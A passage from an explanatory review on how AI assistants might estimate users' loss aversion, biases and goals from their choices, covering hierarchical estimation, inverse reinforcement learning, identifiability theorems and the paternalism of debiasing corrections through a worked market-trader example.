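Here λᵢ is one person's loss aversion, and μ and σ are the average and spread across people, which the method estimates from everyone's choices. When the uncertainties are roughly bell-shaped, the result is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the population average, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Suppose λ averages 1.5 across users with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one user's few choices suggest 2.5 with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for the population and 1/1² = 1 for the user, so the combined estimate is 1.7. If further choices cut the standard error to 0.25 and the user's own estimate stays at 2.5, its weight rises to 16 and the combined estimate becomes 2.3.

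Combining the two sources usually predicts better than using either alone. But the assistant then treats a new user much like everyone else until they have made enough choices to show otherwise. A user whose λ is 2.5 would at first get offers that suit someone at 1.7. The estimates are least accurate for unusual people, whose choices are also the easiest to mistake for errors.

*Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also moves from group to individual, but without the formal statistics. The system groups people by gender, age and income. For each group, a language model proposes formulas for the value of each option, and the system keeps the one that best explains the group's choices. A language model then writes a description of how one person decides and revises it in response to errors. In a test on 500 Swiss travellers choosing between train, car and a high-speed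 metro, the system predicted 81% of choices correctly, compared with 76% for the best rival method. Using only the group formulas reduced accuracy to 66%, and using only the personal descriptions reduced it to 60%.

The probabilities it gave were much less impressive. The researchers scored them by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the system gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. On the travel data, their system scored 1.09, barely better than the 1.10 (ln 3) it would have scored by giving each of the three options a probability of one third. Several ordinary machine-learning methods scored about 0.70. Zhao and colleagues explain that their system avoids extreme probabilities. That may be harmless for guessing which train someone takes, but an assistant with these probabilities couldn't accurately tell its user how sure it was unless its developers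 recalibrated them.

The data also allowed only a weak test of how well the system fits individuals. Each traveller contributed two trips. In a second dataset, on COVID-19 vaccination, each of 300 people contributed one record, which left no other records from the same person for testing the fit. A proper test for one user might fit the model to their first twenty choices and predict the next ten. It should also compare those predictions with ones based on the population average. If the fitted λ does no better, it isn't yet worth using for that user.

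### Inferring the goal and the error together

In the market example, the assistant knew the trader's goal was money and had to estimate only how the trader pursued it. Usually it knows neither the goal nor how the person pursues it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to infer both. It used routes that a person might walk through a small grid of streets to get lunch. Each candidate model combined a set of tastes, beliefs about which places were open, a discount rate, a noise level and a type, either "naive" or "sophisticated". A naive person doesn't foresee temptation, so they take the shortest route to the vegetarian café, pass a doughnut shop on the way and give in. A sophisticated person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

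In one test, a person eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes the long route to the café on the other day. Under a model that treats lapses as noise, the person appears to prefer doughnuts. The fuller model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because someone content with a doughnut would have little reason to make the detour. Of 50 people who looked at the same three routes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café.

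Both figures are close to a coin toss. The 0.59 rises if one assumes beforehand that the person is unlikely to choose very noisily, so it depends partly on a setting that the routes do little to determine. Evans and colleagues started from flat priors on every parameter, with no information about how common temptation or noisy choice is among real people. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that an inference is correct, and the researchers named finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

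*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) puts this kind of inference into an assistant. Its simulated users planned a day trip from a list of 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and never considered adding a place more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant started without knowing a user's interests or whether they had this bias. If a user turned down a suggested museum, they might dislike museums, or the museum might be too far from their route. The assistant suggested one change at a time and updated its estimates of the user's interests and bias after each response. After 11 interactions, users did significantly better with it than with versions that assumed either that everyone had the bias or that nobody did.

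Advising users also compared well with making decisions for them. In a second task, simulated shopkeepers who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand decided how much stock to produce. They earned an average reward of 124 on their own and 186 with advice. A program that fully knew the user's goal and made every decision earned 188, while one that first watched the user to infer the goal and then took over earned 166. De Peuter and Kaski think advice does well partly because users can ignore it when it is bad, whereas a program that has taken over acts on its errors.

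For the day trips, though, a version that could also make its own changes to the plan outperformed the alternatives after 8 interactions instead of 18. One reason was that it could add a distant museum that an anchored user would never have agreed to consider. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that allowing such changes gives the user less control.

Estimates of how quickly the simulated maze-walkers forget became more accurate as the program observed more moves. Zhu and colleagues gave their program eleven candidate rates of forgetting, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In one run the true rate was 0.4, and the program at first could not distinguish it from 0.6 because both rates lead to similar moves, but it could after observing more moves. Across all runs, the average error had fallen by 90% after 45 moves, though it fell more slowly when the users chose more randomly.

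Both studies simulated users with the same kind of model that the assistant was fitting. In the maze study, the true rate of forgetting was on the program's list of candidates. This is a reasonable way to check that the method works, but real users aren't generated from a list of candidate models. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when the model of the user is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a person.

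### Learning about real users from conversation and computer use

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 participants talk with a chatbot and then face one of six classic decision problems. Some of the problems tested framing, where the wording of the options changes people's choices, and others tested status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. The language model GPT-4.1 predicted each person's choice from their demographic details and the conversation so far.

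The model's accuracy ranged from 48% on a choice between restaurants to 76% on an investment. Adding the earlier conversation had raised accuracy from 62% to 76% on the investment, and from 47% to 63% on a choice between public transport and a car. But accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, so the model was relying mainly on the structure of the conversation, which the researchers had written, rather than on what each person said. Any developer who claims that an assistant has learned how its users decide could run a similar check by swapping in another user's history and seeing whether the predictions get worse.

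Four days of screen activity contain far more information about a person than a short chat does. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used screenshots to infer people's motives. A language model turns the screenshots into plain observations, groups those that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and then looks for patterns across days. One inference was that a participant's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior". Nine people rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. They rated the inferences as far more revealing than plain observations (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

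The researchers then used the inferred motives to guide an agent that proposed ways to help. Twelve other people rated its proposals better at meeting their underlying needs than those of an agent that knew only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), and equally useful in the moment. So motives inferred this way can lead to better offers, at least in a small group of frequent AI users. The ratings are weaker evidence that the motives are true, because people readily accept general statements about their character as accurate. Mixing in some statements about somebody else would have been a stricter test. The researchers also did not test whether the motives predicted what anyone would do next.

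Some of the errors bear directly on paternalism. The system inferred that one participant's time cooking with friends conflicted with his research, and it treated the conflict as harmful. The screenshots could show how he spent his time, but the system added the judgement that he spent it badly. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, and said the statement had made him wonder whether he had a problem.

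### Do language models think people are too rational?

Most assistants will probably rely on a language model's general sense of how people behave rather than an explicit statistical model, so it matters whether that sense is accurate. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's actual decisions on 9,831 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Asking GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose produced answers closer to what people had done.

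An assistant that assumes people maximise expected value would misread the market trader. It would have to explain the two refusals in some other way, such as a belief that rain is likely or a dislike of working on Sundays, and might then send the trader better weather forecasts. People make the same assumption about each other. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between GPT-4o's inferences from someone's choices and those of human judges. This is another reason not to treat human agreement as proof in the café experiment.

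Those models are now old, and newer ones choose more rationally for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when its expected value exceeded the sure amount and 3% when it was lower. The much older GPT-4o mini did so 83% and 54% of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, and the comparisons in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a large part of the cause. However, Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

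Human-like choices don't guarantee a human-like process either. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as something like a treat than when it was described as a routine replacement. According to a leading theory, people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues could measure these two changes in ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both. A model could therefore correctly predict that a user will buy the expensive jam for a birthday but misjudge what they would do if its price went up.

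These newer studies all measure what models choose, but a model that always takes the better gamble could still correctly predict that people won't. Pilli and Nallur's experiment is more relevant because it asked models to answer as particular people would. GPT-4.1 mostly simulated people as more biased than they were. In a problem about risk that followed an easy conversation, the change in wording moved people's choices by 0.21 on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions, and GPT-4.1's simulated choices by 1.77. With only a plain instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 was right about whether people showed a bias in 9 of 12 combinations of problem and conversation, and GPT-5 was right in 4. When the instruction told the models to be highly susceptible to biases, GPT-4.1 was right in 7 and GPT-5 in 8.

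So a newer model does not reliably predict people's choices better, and it can err in either direction. It may exaggerate a famous bias and miss a bias in an ordinary choice about money. Pilli and Nallur raise the possibility that the exaggeration occurs because the textbook problem appears so often in the training data. Developers can't fix these errors with a general instruction to treat users as less rational, because the instruction to act biased also led GPT-4.1 to predict biases that people did not show. They would have to check the predictions against choices their own users have made.

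### Whether the estimate still holds next month

A fitted λ is useful only if it describes the user for some time after the choices that produced it. Psychologists check this by measuring the same people twice and correlating the scores. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as good evidence of reliability, usually over one or two weeks, and 0.5 as the minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. But knowing someone's first score narrows the likely range of the second by only 40% when the correlation is 0.8, and by only 13% when it is 0.5.

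Risk attitudes are somewhat stable over time, but how stable depends heavily on how they are measured. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of the adults six months later. A general factor based on self-reports was highly stable, but self-reports were only weakly related to behaviour in laboratory tasks with real money. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They also found that self-reports were more stable than behaviour in such tasks, and that stability varied with age and between areas of life such as investing and drinking. An earlier review by Chuang and Schechter, summarised in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, had called risk attitudes moderately stable.

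Patience seems to be similar. The economists Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger followed about 1,400 people over two years and reported in 2015 that discounting across the group had hardly changed. Individuals were fairly consistent too, but some people's answers shifted, and changes in their income or family did not explain the shifts.

The poor results from laboratory tasks are a problem for the market-stall procedure, which relied entirely on choices between gambles. Part of the problem is that a few noisy choices are a poor measure of anyone. A hierarchical model with many choices per person can separate that noise from real change, but it can't make a measure taken in one area of life valid in another.

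A person's state of mind also matters. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, the effect of wording on the problem about risk was 0.21 after an easy conversation and 0.73 after a mentally demanding one, although status quo bias hardly changed. Different people took part in the two conditions, so this doesn't show how much any one person varies. But it suggests that an assistant that fits its model to users' choices at the end of a long session will overestimate how much wording sways them the next morning. The assistant could at least store the date and circumstances of each choice and give old choices less weight.

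### Choices that the assistant helped to make

Laboratory data also have the advantage that the experimenter decides which choices each person faces, whereas an assistant sees only what the user brings to it. Suppose the trader books 32 of 40 Sundays without asking anyone, because the forecast is good, and consults the assistant about the other 8, which they then refuse. The trader has refused 20% of the pitches, but the assistant's records contain only refusals. Similarly, one participant's data in the screenshot study covered only her spring break. She said the conclusions fitted who she was that week but not how she saw herself in general.

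The assistant's own advice distorts the record further. Suppose it advises the trader to refuse, and the trader automatically follows its advice 60% of the time and otherwise decides as before. A value maximiser now refuses with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.076 = 0.63, and a loss-averse trader with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.651 = 0.86. Starting from even odds between the two, one advised refusal raises the probability of loss aversion to only 0.58, compared with 0.90 after an unprompted refusal. Three advised refusals raise it to 0.72. An assistant that failed to account for its advice would calculate 0.998 instead, and would advise refusing the next pitch with more confidence than before.

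De Peuter and Kaski avoid this mistake by defining the likelihood as the probability of a choice given the earlier advice. A deployed assistant could do the same if it recorded its recommendations and the options it showed. It would also need to estimate how readily the user follows advice, which adds a parameter to fit from the same few choices.

The estimate can't be corrected this way for options the user never saw. If the agent discards every variable tariff, the electricity customer can't accept one, so their record will never contain the choice that would have shown the estimate was wrong.

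## Why choices alone cannot show which were mistakes

Even if the record had no such gaps and the assistant could predict the market trader's response to every possible offer, it couldn't tell which refusals were mistakes, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how well they pursue it.

### Three reasons to refuse the pitch

The trader might refuse the Sunday pitch, with its even chance of gaining £200 or losing £100, because of loss aversion. Ordinary risk aversion, which comes from a curved utility function, could also explain the refusal. With the commonly used exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), a higher a means more caution, and the trader refuses the pitch once a exceeds 0.0048. Or the trader might value every pound equally but wrongly believe that only three Sundays in ten are dry.

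| Why the trader refuses | Value of the pitch to the trader | Help that would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5 | Perhaps correction |
| Each extra pound is worth less (a = 0.005) | 0.5 × 0.632 − 0.5 × 0.649 = −0.008, in units of utility | Respect for the refusal |
| The trader puts the chance of a dry day at 0.3 | 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100 = −10 | Accurate information about the weather |

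If a trader has misjudged the weather, the assistant gives the wrong kind of help by respecting their refusal, and the trader loses £50 a week on average.

Further choices can separate these three explanations. If the stakes rose to a gain of £1,000 or a loss of £150, the trader whose a is 0.005 would still refuse, while the other two would accept. That trader would turn down an even chance of losing £150 however large the prize, which is hard to believe of anyone who could afford the loss. The assistant could then offer the original stakes on a coin toss. A trader who was only wrong about the weather would accept, and a loss-averse one would probably refuse.

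Suppose the trader also refuses the coin toss, and loss aversion fits everything else they do. Two accounts could still explain their choices. On the bias account, they want money, and the extra weight they put on losses is an error in how they pursue it. On the taste account, they make no error, because they really do mind losing £100 as much as they would enjoy gaining £225. Both accounts give the pitch a value of −12.5 and predict the same choice on every other gamble, so no offer can show which is right. But booking the pitch would help the trader if the bias account is right and harm them if the taste account is right.

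### One behaviour, any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives the value to the person of each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The behaviour is a policy π, a list of what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

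The observer in their argument already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer can't help. They show that any policy is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. The trader's choices are therefore consistent with caring only about seeing rain and having a planner that ignores this wish. If an assistant rules out no rewards, then whatever it does, there is some reward for which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the largest regret possible.

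One objection is that such planners are absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner p and reward R. If a pair explains the person, applying p to R gives their whole policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself.

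Some absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner is just a list of what they do. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so they never make a mistake. A third reverses this reward, so every action is the one the person least wants. An assistant that believed the first explanation would find nothing to help with. If it believed the second, it would find nothing to correct, and if it believed the third, it would have a reason to do the opposite of everything the trader does.

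Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, seeing an irrelevant number shifts how much people will pay, and this seems to happen more with chocolate than with wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But in any ordinary language, reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behaviour with a program of about the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a trader who wants to make money from one who wants to lose it but is very bad at doing so.

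People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this is possible because they share normative assumptions that they can't have learned from observation alone, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may think his confidence means he has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. We could probably find out which by watching her on other evenings, but only by relying on many assumptions about people.

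The theorem matters because it applies equally to plausible pairs, such as the bias and taste accounts of loss aversion, and to absurd ones. The absurd pairs pose little practical danger, since no developer will build an assistant that assumes traders love rain. Whenever an assistant labels a choice a mistake, the label depends partly on an assumption that someone put into the model.

### Ordinary assumptions leave the same problem

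Economists have long known that choices alone don't separate beliefs from preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the usual solutions, which assume one in order to estimate the other. When the goal is clear, as when a tennis player serves, researchers can infer beliefs. Otherwise, they usually assume that beliefs are correct and infer preferences. A wrong assumption can still fit the behaviour perfectly. If an assistant assumes that the trader who expects rain knows the true odds, a λ of 2.2 exactly accounts for the value of −10, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that the trader is loss-averse.

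People can also misperceive what happens to them. Suppose a customer's suppliers deliver on time 60% of the time, and the customer remembers half of the late deliveries as punctual. The customer will think the rate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%, and will reorder just like someone with an accurate memory whose suppliers really are on time 80% of the time. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when a bias is fixed in this way, no method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which user is biased. The classifiers they trained to do this were right 50.0% of the time. A simulated observer that also saw the outcomes could tell the two users apart, so an assistant with access to the delivery records would have a much better chance of doing so.

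Lack of attention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one option over another as

ℓ = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the option is on careful reflection, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is any habit, such as picking whatever comes first. A customer who picks each of two phone contracts half the time may find them equally good, or may have missed a large exit fee in one of them. Choices reveal only the total ℓ, however many of them one collects.

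Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose the better option in every pair. But the gap between B and C is much easier to see than the others, so the standard method, which gives each option a single score, ranks B above A. Single scores cannot represent 4.2% of the variation in votes comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, more than the 2.5% expected by chance. Either uneven attention or pooling voters with different tastes would explain this.

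Even when we know exactly how a person's discounting of the future is biased, their choices may not reveal what is best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount unevenly and so reverse their plans, such as someone who joins a gym intending to exercise and then goes home. They prove that such people's behaviour generally does not contain enough information to work out the best policy for them. Deciding which of their conflicting plans counts as best is a separate problem.

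### What a wrong model of the person costs

Experiments on wrong models have mostly used simulated people, whose goals the researchers know because they wrote them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn a person's bias from data instead of assuming one. Their simulated people moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, were tempted by nearby rewards, or underestimated or overestimated their risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers then planned a route using the goals the program had inferred and measured how much of the available reward that route collected.

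The program collected more reward when it learned people's bias than when it assumed that everyone was merely noisy or perfect. It collected 89.5% of the reward when it could first study people whose goals it knew, and 86.4% when it started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly. Assuming that everyone was merely noisy gave 79.7%, and assuming that everyone was perfect gave 67.0%. Both ways of learning required people to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also found that the losses from the approximations in their neural network outweighed the gains from learning the bias.

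The second version of the program collected only 2.6% of the reward when it did not assume that people plan almost perfectly. Yet it predicted people's choices better without that assumption. For the perfect planners, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% when it made the assumption. So the test recommended for the fitted λ, predicting choices that were not used to fit the model, can expose a bad model of someone's behaviour, but passing it is very weak evidence that the model has their goals right.

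Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when a program treated people's systematic biases as random errors, its conclusions about their goals could be less accurate than its guess before it had seen any behaviour. The program often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

A biased person's choices can also reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's, provided the program models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, and the rest merged. The program learned roughly half of what there was to know about the preferences of the most short-sighted drivers, and almost nothing about those of the far-sighted ones. This is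 encouraging for anyone who wants to model biases, but less so for the market trader, because the bias modelled on prospect theory was the only one that never made people's goals easier to infer in the randomly generated tasks that Chan and colleagues used.

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that it can. When people can vary their actions continuously, there is always a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose inferred goal is badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

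Under a further condition, the average squared error in the inferred goal is at most 2/c times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, where c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the goal. The condition is roughly that someone who starts to favour chocolate over vanilla as chocolate gets better never switches back as it improves further. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The more closely the program's model matched this behaviour, the better the program inferred where the pad was.

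That result is reassuring about games, where the experimenters chose the target. The proof assumes that a correct model would identify the goal, and the bound compares the model with what people do given their true goal, so a developer who doesn't know what the trader wants can't calculate the bound. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferred goals are wrong, but applying those conditions also requires knowing something about how the person really decides.

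*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, so uncertainty about the errors widens the range of possible preferences. The method was built for the choices of language models in a repeated game. If it were applied to the trader, it would at least avoid giving a precise λ when a mistaken belief about the weather could explain the same refusals.

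### Evidence that can break the tie

Some choices are more informative than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who treats patients for a heart attack whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. Clear cases reveal nothing about the threshold, but borderline cases show how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. An observer can infer this weighting even if the doctor ignores some test results, as long as the observer can narrow down the rules the doctor might be following. The observer must also know the true probabilities and assume that the doctor is trying to minimise the harm from wrong decisions.

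The easiest further evidence to gather is what the trader believes. The assistant could ask how many of the next ten Sundays they expect to be dry. An answer of three would point to a mistaken belief, and the assistant could then share the weather records. But questions take up the user's time, and their order can change what people say they value. People also tend to treat odds they have read about differently from odds they have experienced. Laidlaw and Russell give this as a reason to prefer observing real decisions. The assistant may also be the one who is wrong, since the trader may know that a football match keeps customers away on some dry Sundays.

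Another approach is to reframe the choice. Suppose the trader has set aside £100 for Sunday. They can keep it, or book the pitch and finish with £300 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. The outcomes are the same as before, but someone who counts from zero no longer sees a loss. A loss-averse trader would now value booking at 0.5 × 300 = 150 and accept. A trader who expects rain would value it at 0.3 × 300 = 90 and still refuse, as would the risk-averse trader.

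A single change of answer is only modest evidence of loss aversion. With θ at 0.05, a loss-averse trader would refuse the original offer and accept the reframed one 60% of the time, but choice noise alone would lead the trader who expects rain to do the same 24% of the time. People may also remember their first answer and stick to it. Even a reliable switch shows that the description matters to the trader, but not which answer was the mistake, unless one assumes that losses should not count extra.

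The assistant could instead show the trader both answers and ask which one they stand by. The trader would then decide, but the way the assistant explains the conflict may influence that decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds about what was rational, which may have come from reflection or from persuasion. An assistant that argues for booking the pitch could easily mistake its own influence for the trader's considered view.

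Deliberate tests can reveal a bias that watching a user's choices does not. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. A biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. In their simulations, detection took 16 rounds when the observer could force the choice and 27 when it could not. They say that even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with the user's consent. The test can fail to detect biases that don't depend on what the user believes.

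Response times and eye movements can help distinguish a close decision from an inattentive one, as Xing suggests, but few people would want an assistant to track their eyes while they choose an electricity tariff.

This evidence cannot show whether loss aversion is a bias or a taste without a normative assumption. A developer could assume, for instance, that a trader's only goal at the market is to make money. This assumption requires no data and gives the assistant a clear answer, but if it is wrong about a particular trader, their choices will never reveal the error, because every later refusal will look like another mistake. Whether an assumption is defensible depends on the person's goals, not on statistics. The assistant can at least state the assumption clearly enough for the trader to reject it, for example by asking whether it should treat a £100 loss as simply £100.

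## Deciding what counts as the user's own goal

Asking the trader whether a £100 loss should count as just £100 takes time, and economists have proposed a way to avoid asking. They fit a decision model to a person's choices, treat some of its parameters as errors, and take whatever remains as the person's own goal. Even if the model fits perfectly, it is doubtful that what remains is what the person wants.

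### Removing the bias and keeping the utility

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, worked out the procedure for health surveys. To decide how to spend its money, a health service may want to know how people rate life with constant back pain, for example, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. One survey method asks people to compare that life with a gamble between full health and death, and to name the chance of full health that would make the two equally good. Another fixes the chance and asks which state of health, if guaranteed, would be as good as the gamble. The answers would agree if people maximised expected utility, but people are usually more cautious when they name the chance. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, because that question makes life with back pain the reference point and death a loss from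 it.

To correct for this, they fit a version of prospect theory to people's choices. The fit yields a utility function, a value of λ and the strength of any probability weighting. They keep the utility function and set λ and the weighting parameters to 1, where they have no effect. They then recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a user can pay £120 for cover against a 1% chance of losing £10,000, an expected loss of £100. From the user's earlier choices, an assistant has estimated that every pound counts the same to them, that their loss aversion, λ, is 2.25, and that they treat a 1% chance as if it were 2%. Going without cover is then worth −2.25 × 0.02 × 10,000 = −450 and paying the premium is worth −2.25 × 120 = −270, so the user buys the cover. λ multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect this choice. Without λ and the probability weighting, the figures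 are −100 and −120, and the assistant would advise against the cover.

Bleichrodt and colleagues meant the correction for cases where nobody can resolve the inconsistencies with the person. As Sugden (2022) points out in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, they called it "quick and dirty" and blamed the inconsistencies on the survey methods, not on the people answering. An assistant that talks to its user every day can't justify the correction the same way, because it can ask the user about the inconsistencies.

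Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, considers whether advice of this kind counts as means paternalism. Thoma grants that expected utility is the right standard for rational choice, that prospect theory describes how people choose, and that means paternalism is sometimes acceptable. But means paternalism requires an adviser to have a reliable way to tell what the person's ends are, and to be confident of finding better means to those ends than the person would. Thoma argues that the correction meets neither condition.

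### What the remaining utility measures

The procedure assumes that people care only about outcomes, such as how much money they end up with. But they may also care about the gamble itself, including the thrill, the anxiety of not knowing, or the chance of getting through the year without a loss. If the insured user pays £120 partly to stop worrying, peace of mind is one of their goals, and the correction leaves it out.

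Economists often respond by describing outcomes more fully, so that "no loss" becomes "no loss, after a year of worry". But the assistant would have to know which description fits which user, and it can't always tell from their choices, because a user who cares only about money can make exactly the same choices as one who cares about the chance of avoiding any loss.

The same difficulty applies to λ, since choices alone can't show whether a dislike of losses is a bias or a taste. Bleichrodt and colleagues exempt people who have intrinsic reasons to mind losses more, and correct only the part of loss aversion that depends on irrelevant wording. Thoma doubts that anyone could separate the two in practice. Ruling out ends that depend on how a person sees a situation would also restrict what people are allowed to care about, which a means paternalist is not supposed to do.

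Even when the outcomes are fully described, the utility function may not measure how much the person values each one. Thoma's example is a Cookie Monster who enjoys the hundredth cookie as much as the first, but is cautious, so he values an even chance of 0 or 100 cookies only as much as 45 cookies for certain. An expected-utility model can represent this only with a curve on which each further cookie adds less utility. The curve's shape reflects his caution, which Thoma calls pure risk aversion, not his enjoyment. The utility function in prospect theory could also mix a person's attitude to risk with how much they value the outcomes.

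Two studies cited by Thoma give some evidence on the other side. In both, utilities estimated with prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. But one, by Abdellaoui and colleagues, used only gambles with two possible money prizes and no losses, so it provides little evidence about insurance.

The corrected preferences also depend on which version of prospect theory the analyst starts with. Suppose an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth £45 to someone. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, an α of 0.87 would account for this, because each further pound of gain then matters less. Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would regard this effect as a bias too, and removing it raises the value of the gamble to £50. Bleichrodt and colleagues use a version that places the effect in the utility of final outcomes,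 so they would treat the same caution as part of what the person values and leave the gamble at £45.

### Risk neutrality that nobody chose

Even if the remaining utility measures exactly how much the user values each outcome, Thoma argues that rationality doesn't require choosing the option with the highest average value, as the procedure recommends. The Cookie Monster and his cousin, the Cookie Aficionado, both value all cookies equally. Offered 47 certain cookies or an even chance of 0 or 100, he takes the 47, while she takes the gamble because it is worth 50 certain cookies to her. Neither seems irrational, and both can satisfy the rules of expected utility theory, with differently shaped utility functions. An adviser who made the Cookie Monster gamble would only replace one reasonable way of pursuing cookies with another. Thoma compares this to forcing someone to take the right-hand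 road when the left-hand one leads to the same place equally well.

The correction has the same effect on the insured user. The figures below are the highest premiums that four models imply for the cover. The third model uses a logarithmic utility function, so each halving of a person's wealth lowers utility by the same amount. The fourth uses the exponential function that could explain the market trader's refusals.

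| Model of the user | Highest premium worth paying | Buy at £120? |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory as fitted | £200 | Yes |
| The same utility with λ and weighting removed | £100 | No |
| Expected utility, logarithmic, with £30,000 of wealth | £121 | Yes |
| Expected utility, exponential, with a = 0.005 | about £9,080 | Yes |

The third person doesn't violate any rule of expected utility theory. They would lose a third of everything they own if things went badly, so it is reasonable to pay £20 more than the expected loss to avoid that.

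A defender of the correction could reply that something has to change, because the insured user breaks the rules by treating a 1% chance as 2%. Thoma accepts this, but would have the adviser change as little as possible by looking for the expected-utility model closest to the person's actual choices. For a cautious person, this model will usually have a curved utility function, which preserves much of their caution.

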